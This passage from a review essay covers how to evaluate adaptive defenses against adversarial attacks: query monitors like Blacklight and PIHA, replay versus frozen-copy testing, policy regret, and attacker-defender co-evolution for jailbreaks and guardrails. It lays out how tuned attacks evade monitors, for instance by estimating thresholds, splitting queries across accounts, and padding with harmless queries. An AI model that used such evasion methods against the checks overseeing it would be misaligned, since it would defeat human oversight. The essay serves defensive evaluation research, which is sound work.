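Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, break a monitor down into a few parts. A feature extractor *E* turns each query *x* into a short description, and a similarity search compares this with the descriptions in a store *Q* of past queries. In the simplest version, the monitor raises an alarm when the closest match exceeds a threshold μ:

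$$\max_{x_k\in Q}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x),E(x_k)\big) > \mu$$

A query monitor rejects a query or bans the account when the query is too similar to earlier ones. The monitor that Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2019 compares queries only within a single account, and bans the account if a query is too similar, on average, to its 50 closest matches. Attack methods have since become more efficient. Feng and colleagues found that an attacker could divide an unmodified attack among 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the method, and succeed on at least 98% of images.

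Blacklight and PIHA, two newer monitors, keep one store of past queries for all users and reject new queries that are too similar, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. The Blacklight paper had reported that the monitor stopped every attack tried against it, including attacks that randomly rotated or shifted each query to disguise it. These random changes hide the similarity between queries, but they also spoil the information the attacker is trying to collect.

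Feng and colleagues noticed that an attacker can learn about the monitor's threshold from each rejection. Their method uses early queries to estimate how different two queries must be to avoid rejection. It then spaces later queries just far enough apart and replaces any that the monitor rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which monitor is in use, and the monitor kept running throughout the tests. The table gives the range of success rates for each target across six attacks, each with up to 100,000 queries.

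| Monitor | Data | Unmodified attacks | Tuned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Industrial malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

An attacker can choose the best method, and in every row the best one succeeded on at least 99% of targets. IIoT-SDA had already failed against one of the unmodified attacks.

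The monitors made attacks only slightly more expensive. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a defense and 1,540 against Blacklight. At the prices commercial services charged, the difference was less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for an ImageNet attack that used only the model's predicted labels and had to produce one particular wrong label.

Making Blacklight's threshold stricter helped little. When Feng and colleagues set it so that less similar queries also triggered the alarm, every tuned attack still succeeded on more than 63% of targets, and false alarms on about a million ordinary images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Running Blacklight and PIHA together did not stop the attacks either.

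### Monitors designed after the retest

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both false alarms and evasion to monitors that compare queries one pair at a time. It argues that such a monitor will sometimes flag innocent users, while an attacker only has to keep each pair below the threshold to evade it.

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) kept the pairwise comparison but improved the feature extractor, training it on altered and attacked versions of the same images so that it would describe all versions of a picture similarly. The system detected seven standard attacks more than 99% of the time within five queries, and the paper reports that it also resisted three kinds of adaptive attack. When it finds a match, it can return the stored answer to the earlier query instead of a rejection. This withholds the signal that the tuned attacks relied on, but a false alarm could give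 an innocent user the answer to someone else's picture.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a second check to a monitor that detects similar queries. The similarity check uses hidden random choices, which make it harder to predict. The monitor then tests whether the model's confidence scores follow a pattern over time, as they do when each query depends on earlier answers. In one test, this monitor flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 100 harmless sequences of surveillance stills. Blacklight also flagged all the attacks, but it flagged at least 96 of the 100 harmless sequences on both datasets.

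The evidence that the new monitor resists tuned attacks is weaker. Two attacks that used the method from Feng and colleagues had no success within 50,000 queries, but the test covered only 20 images from each dataset, so the true success rate could be as high as about 14%.

The attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. In the same test, they never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. The earlier study's larger query budget does not explain the gap, because its successful attacks needed only about 1,600 and 3,300 queries on average. In the 2026 paper, the unmodified versions took at least 20,000 queries even with no defense. The new monitor's score of zero is hard to interpret until someone reproduces the earlier results against Blacklight and then runs the same attacks on the new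 monitor.

### Telling higher costs from fewer weaknesses

Movement can make an attacker search more often without making any single search harder. Let *c* be the average cost of finding an adversarial example against one pool, and *t* the chance that an example still works after the pool changes. If the attacker searches again only when the old example fails, the expected cost of having a working example for each of *R* pools is roughly

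$$c\,\big[1+(R-1)(1-t)\big]$$

A fixed model corresponds to *t* = 1, and the attacker's total effort is *c*. With five pools that share no weaknesses, the total is 5*c*. Morphence's replay results give about 4.5*c* for MNIST but only 1.8*c* for CIFAR-10. These estimates ignore the effort of checking old examples and assume that every pool is equally hard to attack.

A success rate cannot separate these cases, because a patient attacker might reach 100% in all of them. A test of a rotating defense therefore has to report the attacker's effort per success with rotation on and off, and the share of earlier successful attacks that still work after each change of pool. The tester should measure that share using an attack chosen to transfer well. The report also has to state how many times the models changed during the test, since MTDeep shows that a defense designed to switch models can end up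 not switching.

The useful measures of a query monitor are the extra effort an attacker needs per success and the rate of false refusals at the same threshold. The monitor does not fix the classifier's weaknesses. An attacker who finds an adversarial example on a substitute model needs only one query to use it, so the monitor has no similar queries to detect. Feng and colleagues, like earlier researchers studying monitors, did not test such transferred attacks, so their results cover only attackers who search by querying the defended model.

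## Why can neither replayed attacks nor a frozen copy give the right number?

A defense that bans accounts or changes its models affects how many attempts an attacker gets and how likely each one is to work. Neither of the two usual tests, replaying attacks and attacking a frozen copy, accounts for this. An invented example shows how much their results can differ for the same defense.

Suppose a filter that screens requests to a language model has learned to block every attack in its records. Each new attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, regardless of earlier ones. Each attacker gets 20 attempts, but the filter bans an account after five failures. The attack success rate is the share of attackers who get through at least once.

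| Test | Attempts per attacker | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded attacks | 20, all known to the filter | 1 − 1²⁰ | 0% |
| Frozen copy without bans | 20 new ones | 1 − 0.95²⁰ | 64% |
| Live, one account | 5 new ones | 1 − 0.95⁵ | 23% |
| Live, four accounts | 4 × 5 = 20 new ones | 1 − 0.95²⁰ | 64% |

About 64% of attackers beat the frozen copy with at least one of their 20 new attempts. With the ban in force, an attacker with one account gets only five attempts and succeeds 23% of the time. An attacker with four accounts gets all 20 attempts and succeeds 64% of the time, the same rate as against the frozen copy.

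The frozen copy therefore gives the right figure for an attacker with four accounts and nearly three times the right figure for an attacker with one. Which attacker matters more depends on how hard accounts are to get. One account succeeds 22.6% of the time, so an attacker who keeps buying accounts needs 4.4 on average to succeed. The ban would hardly matter if accounts cost a dollar each, but it might stop almost everyone if opening one required a passport check.

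The example also assumes that each attempt's chance of success stays at 5%, which is unrealistic when both sides learn. If the filter learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, on any account, the attacker's total chance would level off just below 10%, however many accounts they bought. If instead the attacker learned faster, and the chance rose from 5% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% over five attempts, a single account would give them a 56% chance of success. Replaying old attacks shows neither effect, and a frozen copy can show only the attacker's learning.

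### Attackers who react

The theory of online learning, which studies algorithms that choose repeatedly and learn from the results, explains the replay error precisely. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) considers a learner that picks an action each round and receives a loss between 0 and 1. The learner sees the loss of the action it took, but not the losses other actions would have produced. For a defender, the action could be the choice of filter, and the loss could be the share of attacks that get through.

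An *oblivious* adversary fixes in advance the loss for each action in each round. With an *adaptive* adversary, the loss can also depend on the learner's earlier actions. Weather is oblivious because rain does not depend on the forecast. A static attack suite is also oblivious, but most real attackers are adaptive.

The standard measure of a learner's performance is its *regret*. When the alternatives are single actions *y* repeated in every round, regret over *T* rounds is

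$$\text{regret}=\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

*X*ₜ is the learner's action in round *t*, and *f*ₜ gives the loss for that round, given all the actions so far. Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret* instead:

$$\text{policy regret}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

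The formulas differ in the history before *y*. Ordinary regret uses the loss *y* would have had in each round if the adversary had still been reacting to the learner's own past actions. Policy regret uses the loss *y* would have had if the learner had played it from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. The two are equal for an oblivious adversary. Replaying a log against a new filter makes the ordinary comparison, because people designed the logged attacks against the old filter. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) raises a related problem with public collections of prompt attacks, many of which model providers already block easily.

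In an invented example, a defender can run filter A or filter B, each of which misses a different attack, and the attacker always sends the attack that the previous day's filter misses. The defender runs A for 100 days. From the second day on, the attacker sends the attack that A misses, and it gets through 99 times. B would have caught all 99 of these logged attacks, so the ordinary regret is 99. But if the defender had run B from the start, the attacker would have sent the attack that B misses, and B would also have lost 99 times, so the policy regret is zero.

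Alternating the filters would have stopped every attack, because this attacker is always a day behind. This would work only until the attacker noticed the pattern, and we can't tell from the log how soon that would be.

A bad defense can even score well on ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that finds an action after which the adversary always gives every action the maximum loss in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating this action, it loses almost every round, but its regret stops growing because every alternative in the comparison loses just as much.

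### What a learner can guarantee

The first main theorem in the 2012 paper is that, for any learner, some adaptive adversary makes the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round never shrinks to zero. The proof uses an adversary that reacts only to the first action. Every action has zero loss in the first round. If the learner's first action was *y*, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, the loss stays at zero. Over *T* rounds, a learner that starts with *y* with probability *p* has an expected loss of *p*(*T* − 1), while repeating any other action from the start would have led to zero loss. Ordinary regret is zero here because no later choice would have reduced the loss. A security counterpart would be a defense whose first version leaks a secret the defender can never replace.

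The second theorem is positive, but it requires an adversary with limited memory, whose choices depend only on the learner's last *m* actions. The learner keeps each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than *m*, and learns only from the block's average loss. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most *R(J)* over *J* rounds, the new one has

$$\text{policy regret}\;\le\;\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

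The first term is the ordinary regret over *T*/τ blocks, multiplied by the length of a block. The second accounts for up to *m* rounds at the start of each block when the adversary is still reacting to the previous action. The third covers an unfinished final block. When the learner chooses among a fixed set of actions, the best block length gives policy regret that grows roughly as *T* to the power 2/3.

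This growth is slower than *T*, so the average regret per round approaches zero, but this can take a long time. With two filters and an attacker who remembers one round, the main term of the guarantee is about 4.3 × *T*^(2/3). Over 1,000 rounds, that allows a policy regret of 430, or 43% of the maximum possible loss, and over a million rounds, about 4%. If the defender chooses a filter once a day, 1,000 rounds take almost three years.

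A defense cannot always keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some adversaries, any sequence of actions that does well on one measure must do badly on the other. In an invented example of this conflict, a strict filter always misses ten fewer attacks than a lenient one on the same day, but it provokes attackers to work harder the next day.

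| Filter yesterday | Missed today by the lenient filter | Missed today by the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 10 |
| Strict | 50 | 40 |

The strict filter looks better today whatever happened yesterday. A defender who wants low ordinary regret therefore has to run it nearly all the time and misses 40 attacks a day, whereas running the lenient filter all the time would miss only 20.

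The same paper shows that this conflict disappears in two-player games if both players use learning rules that have low ordinary regret and respond only gradually to each other's recent moves. Some attackers may behave this way, such as a spammer who slowly shifts effort towards whatever works, but an attacker who abandons a jailbreak as soon as it fails does not.

More detailed records would not solve the problem either. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers a learner who sees the opponent's complete strategy after every round. This gives no advantage in general, because the learner still does not know which strategy the opponent would have chosen against a different policy.

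*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026), which has the newest result, lists cybersecurity as one motivation and gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*. This result too relies on assumptions about the opponent. The opponent must have limited memory, and a small change in the learner's policy must change the opponent's response only slightly. Security patches often break the second condition, because a small patch may close the one hole an attacker was using, and the attacker then switches to an entirely different attack.

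### Does a frozen copy give the attacker too much?

An adaptive attack on a frozen copy avoids the replay error because the attacker reacts to the defense under test. Critics object that the attacker can query the copy freely, without risking detection, and knows its hidden state, while the defender never responds.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the fullest version of this case in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that reviewers expect defenses to be nearly perfect but accept attacks that rest on generous assumptions. Their example is an attack on software that detects hospital staff opening patient records improperly. In one version, the attacker knows only 30% of a week's access log, which is still almost 25,000 entries. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 entries in that time.

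#### Free queries

Research on attacks that see only a model's answers usually counts every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, separate out the flagged queries, meaning those that the classifier labels as bad, because they can lead to a suspension or a ban:

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

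*c*₀ is the small cost of any query, and *c*_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. On ImageNet, at least half of the queries in every existing attack measured were flagged. RayS, the attack with the fewest queries, typically needed 328 per image, 244 of them flagged. Under the five-failure ban in the invented example, 244 flagged queries would require 49 accounts, not four.

Attackers can also adapt to a penalty on flagged queries. Many attacks repeatedly search between an accepted image and a blocked one for the point where the classifier's answer changes. Halving the interval each time finds this point quickly, but about half of the queries are flagged. Moving in small steps from the accepted side takes many more queries, but only one is flagged. Using this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues cut RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, while total queries rose by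 a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. The improved attack would still need more than 20 accounts under the invented ban. It also worked on a commercial detector of sexual images, where it typically needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, although the changes to the images were noticeable.

Other attacks gained less from this approach. One reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that even cheap queries add up, since some of these attacks sent millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, a million unflagged queries cost ten times as much as a hundred flagged ones.

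#### No risk of detection

Eykholt and colleagues measured how much a simple monitor affects the success of attacks. Without one, two standard attacks on CIFAR-10 models succeeded in all 100 trials. They then tested three monitors that each compared new queries with the previous 50, and counted a trial as a success only if the attack worked before the monitor detected it. The attacks succeeded in between 6 and 49 trials out of 100.

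Both ends of that range come from projected gradient descent, which requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can search offline, where the monitor can't observe the search. Square Attack does depend on queries, and it succeeded in 8 to 34 trials.

The trials may also have allowed changes to an image beyond the usual limit. In a standard run, Square Attack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy only from 82.60% to 81.32%, yet every trial without a monitor succeeded against the same model. The comparison between trials with and without a monitor is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

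The attacker can also send harmless queries between attack rounds, so that the earlier rounds drop out of the monitor's memory. With gaps of up to 35 queries, the attacker succeeded in at most 25 of 100 trials, but with longer gaps nearly every attack succeeded. Square Attack took about 15 rounds on the adversarially trained model, so gaps of 50 would add roughly 750 queries. Eykholt and colleagues answer that the attacker has to guess how much the monitor keeps in memory, and that even delaying the attack gives the defender time to react.

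The stronger reply is that attackers can rehearse on their own copy of the model. The email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Outside researchers sent it many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to design emails that evaded the original. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky did much the same to their own malware detector, using only its verdicts. Training a copy takes many queries, but they need not resemble one another, so a monitor that looks for near-duplicate queries might miss them.

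Eykholt and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same cases. Both services let people query them freely, and ordinary logging and rate limits might have exposed the attackers while they were still gathering data. A defense that learns also makes an attacker's private copy go out of date. That helps less if old attacks still work after an update, as nearly four in five did when Morphence changed its CIFAR-10 models.

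#### Knowledge of hidden state

A tester who attacks a frozen copy may know thresholds, stored queries and learned rules that an outsider would not normally see. Such secrets can leak, however. Eykholt and colleagues report that the face recognition company Clearview AI left source code and passwords on a misconfigured server, which could have let an attacker download information about its models. Attackers can also infer hidden settings, such as a query monitor's threshold.

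A fair test has to distinguish secrets that exist before the attack from those generated during it. A rule library is stored on disk and may be stolen, so it is reasonable to give the attacker yesterday's copy, perhaps with a delay that reflects how long a leak would take. The defender's private random numbers cannot leak before they are drawn, so giving them to the attacker in advance tests a different system.

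#### A defender who never responds

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging a defense partly by how fast it recovers. Attackers have publicly broken even strong fixed defenses within hours of release, so the paper proposes watching for new jailbreaks and blocking whole classes of them after a few examples. A test on a frozen copy can't measure this recovery because the copy doesn't learn from those examples.

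The proposal assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if checking is too slow or expensive to do while the model is answering. The provider cannot respond to an attack that nobody notices, and responding does not help if a single success does irreversible damage. A spammer's trick loses most of its value if the filter learns it after a day, but someone who wanted one set of instructions for a weapon already has them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of rapid response depends on the kind of misuse and on how quickly the provider acts.

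#### Attacks that do not exist yet

All four objections suggest that a frozen-copy test exaggerates the danger. But the test can also understate the danger, because the tester can only use attacks that people have already thought of. Athalye and colleagues wrote that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

In the invented example, the 5% reflects today's best attack method. If a better one raised it to 10%, the success rate would rise from 23% to 41% with one account and from 64% to 88% with four. A frozen-copy result can therefore be too low because stronger attacks may exist. Its assumptions can also make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

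### The dispute over realistic attackers

Many of these objections depend on who the attackers are. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defenses researchers propose. The team, from both universities and companies, began the paper after a seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

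Apruzzese and colleagues found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that they could trace to adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data on roughly 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller set that they examined closely, the attackers had used old tricks, which Eykholt and colleagues list as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

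The second case is Facebook's spam detection system. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning model at the end. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker gets little of the feedback needed to search for an attack that works. Testing attacks on the final model alone would overestimate how easily spam gets through.

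Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The team concluded that defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still worth having, because such attackers are more common.

Apruzzese and colleagues have weaker evidence about attackers than their title suggests. They answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their phishing sample contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confident in the wrong answer. Incident reports also rarely explain how an attacker found a working input.

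The debate continues in network intrusion detection, where models scan network traffic for signs of an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that earlier studies of whether these attacks are practical ignored how modern models keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot normally query these systems or see their gradients, and concludes that the drawbacks of most defenses against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in this setting.

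However, attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could run the same search with less guidance by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. In that case, gradients mainly save the tester time, and a more patient attacker may find the same weaknesses without them.

The point about gradients matters even less for language models, since the most successful attacks by Nasr and colleagues did not need the target's gradients. Simple tactics can also be very effective when experts use them. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team relied only on its knowledge of the field and needed 320 queries, less than half the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search for each target.

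The case for worst-case testing does not depend on what attackers do today. Since the nineteenth century, cipher designers have assumed that the enemy knows the system, because a design that depends on secrecy can fail without warning. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard. They accept defenses that rely on the attacker's limited computation, as encryption does, but only if breaking them would take far more computation than existing technology can supply. They also agree that filters that fail this test can still be useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

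For a fixed defense, a worst-case test is compatible with an estimate of the resources an attack requires, because the test shows whether an attack exists and the estimate shows who could carry it out. If the defense learns, giving the attacker unlimited time also gives the defense unlimited updates, so the result depends on how much the attacker can do between updates.

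## How can you tell progress from going in circles when attacker and defender train together?

*Co-evolution* is one way to give both sides time to adapt. Attacker and defender train for repeated rounds, each against the other's latest version. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* and note that a new attack or an updated defense changes which of the other side's methods still work.

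The obvious measure of progress, how often the current attacker beats the current defender, stays flat if both sides improve at the same rate. Similarly, predators and prey can both become faster over many generations while the share of prey that escapes remains the same. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is.

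The score can also rise while the defense gets worse overall. Suppose an attacker spends several rounds refining one kind of role-play jailbreak, and the defender trains only on those prompts. The defender blocks more of them each round but gradually loses its ability to recognise requests disguised as code. Nobody notices this loss until an attacker tries code again. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such relative scores over time "effectively meaningless", because the opponents change from one point to the next.

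### A defense that returns to where it started

A defense can pass every test against the latest attack without improving overall. In an invented example, there are three families of attack, A, B and C, and the defense can block only two at a time. Whenever it learns to block a new family, it stops blocking the one it learned longest ago. The attacker always uses the family that the defense isn't currently blocking.

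| | Defense 0 (blocks A, B) | Defense 1 (blocks B, C) | Defense 2 (blocks C, A) | Defense 3 (blocks A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 0 (family C) | **Succeeds** | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Attack 1 (family A) | Blocked | **Succeeds** | Blocked | Blocked |
| Attack 2 (family B) | Blocked | Blocked | **Succeeds** | Blocked |
| Attack 3 (family C) | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked | **Succeeds** |

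Every update stops the attack that prompted it. Defense 1 blocks Attack 0, Defense 2 blocks Attack 1, and Defense 3 blocks Attack 2. Yet the attacker always has an attack family that works, as the bold cells on the diagonal show. After three updates, the defense is back in its first state.

A defense with unlimited room, facing an attacker who invents a new family every round, would score the same against the latest attack as the defense in the table above. Each new attack would succeed before the update and fail after it. But the one with unlimited room would still block everything it had ever learned, so every cell to the right of the diagonal would read "Blocked". In the table above, the top right cell reads "Succeeds" because Attack 0 works again on Defense 3. A tester can tell the two defenses apart only by checking cells away from the diagonal.

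The retest also has to go back far enough. Defense 2 blocks both earlier attacks, and Defense 3 blocks the two most recent ones. A developer who retests against only the last two attacks would therefore find no forgetting. Nobody knows a cycle's length in advance, which is a reason to save every version.

Replaying old attacks is a good way to detect forgetting, though it measures robustness to new attacks poorly. Saving the attacker and letting it search again detects forgetting even better, because an old prompt may fail after a trivial change in the defense, while a saved attacker can look for another prompt that uses the same trick.

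### Testing against earlier generations

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs by selection and mutation, ran into this problem in the 1990s. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed in 1995 testing current players against their opponents' ancestors. At the end of a run, the best player from each generation competes against the best opponent from that generation and every earlier one. The results form a grid of shaded cells called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent".

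If players keep improving, they beat distant ancestors by wider margins than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly across the plot. Diagonal bands appear if the two sides are cycling, because players beat some generations of ancestors and lose to others. The three-family example would produce a band every three generations.

Real plots are seldom that clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they called "tartan". None of the 22 had regular bands. Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling.

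Cartlidge and Bullock tested that reading on rock-paper-scissors, where they knew cycles should occur. They evolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing rock, paper or scissors, and the best scorers were more likely to reproduce. In the simplest version, the populations went through a full cycle about every 40 generations. Even then, the bands became obvious only after the researchers blurred and sharpened the image. Further experiments showed that a tartan plot can come from irregular cycling or from random drift, in which strategies change without pressure from the opponent.

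They therefore recommend looking at what the players do as well as who wins. In their study, they marked each generation in which the best player strongly favoured a particular move, and the favoured moves recurred in the same order, which confirmed the cycle. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be a record of which attack families each version blocks.

CIAO plots also leave out half of the possible matches, because no player meets an opponent from a later generation. Tournaments across all generations include these matches, which can reveal wasted training. If the oldest defense resists the newest attacks as well as the newest defense does, the updates have added nothing against those attacks. A tester reading the matrix of results should compare defenders against the same attacker, or attackers against the same defender.

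### Why a single rating fails

With dozens of results in a matrix, it is tempting to give each version a single rating. The best-known system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It predicts the probability that player *i* beats player *j* from the difference between their ratings, *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}$$

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo ratings are still widely used, including to rank language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. But Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where all three moves get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between rock and paper even though paper always wins.

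In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found the same failure in real results from three Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a "value" network that judges positions and the other a "policy" network that suggests moves. The third was Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) beats AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
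| AlphaGo (policy) beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo named the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. No other choice of ratings could have fixed this. Balduzzi and colleagues show that ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if, for every three players,

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}+\log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}=0$$

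where *p*_AB is the probability that A beats B. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three terms are positive and cannot add up to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore split the results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot. Their improved predictions, in the last column, give each player two extra numbers to describe the cyclic part.

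A similar rule applies even though attackers play only defenders. A single rating for each attacker and each defender works only if the gap between any two attackers is the same against every defender. In the three-family example, family C beats Defense 0 and family A does not, while the reverse is true of Defense 1. Each family beats one of the three distinct defenses, so their average scores are equal. These averages are correct, but they don't show that every defense has an attack that always works.

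Balduzzi and colleagues instead propose *Nash averaging*, which scores each player against the mixture of opponents that results when both sides choose their mixtures optimally. In the three-family example, the attacker would use each family a third of the time and the defender would block each pair of families a third of the time, so one in three attacks would succeed on average.

That figure also suggests a better defense, which is to secretly pick a new pair of families at random to block for each request. No family would then get through more than a third of the time. The defense in the table can also block two families at a time, but it loses to every current attack because the attacker can work out which family it has dropped. An attacker who can retry would still beat the random defense in three attempts on average.

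Another advantage of Nash averaging is that duplicates don't affect it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 99% probability. Adding an exact copy of C makes B look strongest and A weakest in a simple average, because B usually beats C and A usually loses to it. Nash averaging still rates all of them equally. Collections of jailbreaks often contain many variants of one trick, so a simple average over them can mislead in the same way.

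The method can weigh only the attacks in the data, and a small change in the results can shift the weights abruptly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises the method for "adversarial task selection", meaning that it puts weight on only some of the tasks. This is a drawback for ranking general ability, but it matters less in security, where a real attacker would also concentrate on the attacks that work.

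### Three co-evolution studies from 2026

Recent studies fill in very different amounts of the matrix. *NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) trains a program to disguise network traffic against a censor's classifier. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains jailbreaks against a guardrail. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoSafety, which trains an attacker against a small model that protects a larger one. In all three, the attacks come from a training partner rather than from a deployed service's traffic.

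| Study | Old attacks retested? | Attacker from outside the training loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Not in the reported rounds | Not in the reported rounds |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes, every saved attacker against every saved guardrail | Unseen attack families, but only as fixed prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, after further training on new attacks | Yes, but with prompts chosen before the defense was added |

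#### NetGuise: only the diagonal

NetGuise helps people evade censorship, so the user is the "attacker" and the censor is the "defender". The censor's classifier tries to identify an application from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. NetGuise pads and delays those packets to make a blocked application look like a particular allowed one.

In each round, the researchers trained a new version of NetGuise and tested it on the current classifier. They then labelled the disguised connections correctly, added a sample of them to the original training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch. The table gives the share of connections that the classifier mistook for the intended application.

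| Round | Evasion rate | Recovered by the classifier since the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | – |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the censor has an advantage but gains less each round. The steady fall in the evasion rate is some evidence against a simple cycle. If the disguises from round 0 had become fully effective again, a newly trained attacker might have rediscovered them and brought the rate back up.

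But this argument depends on the attacker finding the best available disguise each time, and training can fail to find it. Forgetting is also possible, because each classifier trains on disguised connections from the latest round only, so the final one never trained on those from rounds 0 to 2. Running the saved attackers from those rounds against the final classifier would show, with little extra work, whether it still catches their disguises.

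Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of contest with three rival evasion methods. By round 4, the best of them evaded the classifier only 17.8% of the time. Each method faced a classifier trained on that method's traffic, so these results do not show how well a classifier trained against one method would detect another.

The study also tried the simpler defense of letting the classifier wait for 50 packets. This reduced the evasion rate from 82.4% to 43.6%, almost exactly what four rounds of retraining had achieved. However, NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets, so the attacker had not adapted to the change. All these figures also depend on NetGuise being able to see all 30 packets before altering any. When it had to act on each packet as it arrived, its average evasion rate against an unadapted classifier was 33.2%.

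#### DARWIN: the whole matrix

DARWIN's attacker keeps a pool of jailbreak strategies, which grows from 50 to 200 as the system collects ideas from public sources and recombines existing ones. The attacker can apply up to three strategies to the same request. The guardrail trains for 20 rounds on what the attacker produces. Most of its training examples are harmless requests, and half of those are disguised with the same strategies so that the guardrail learns to judge the underlying request.

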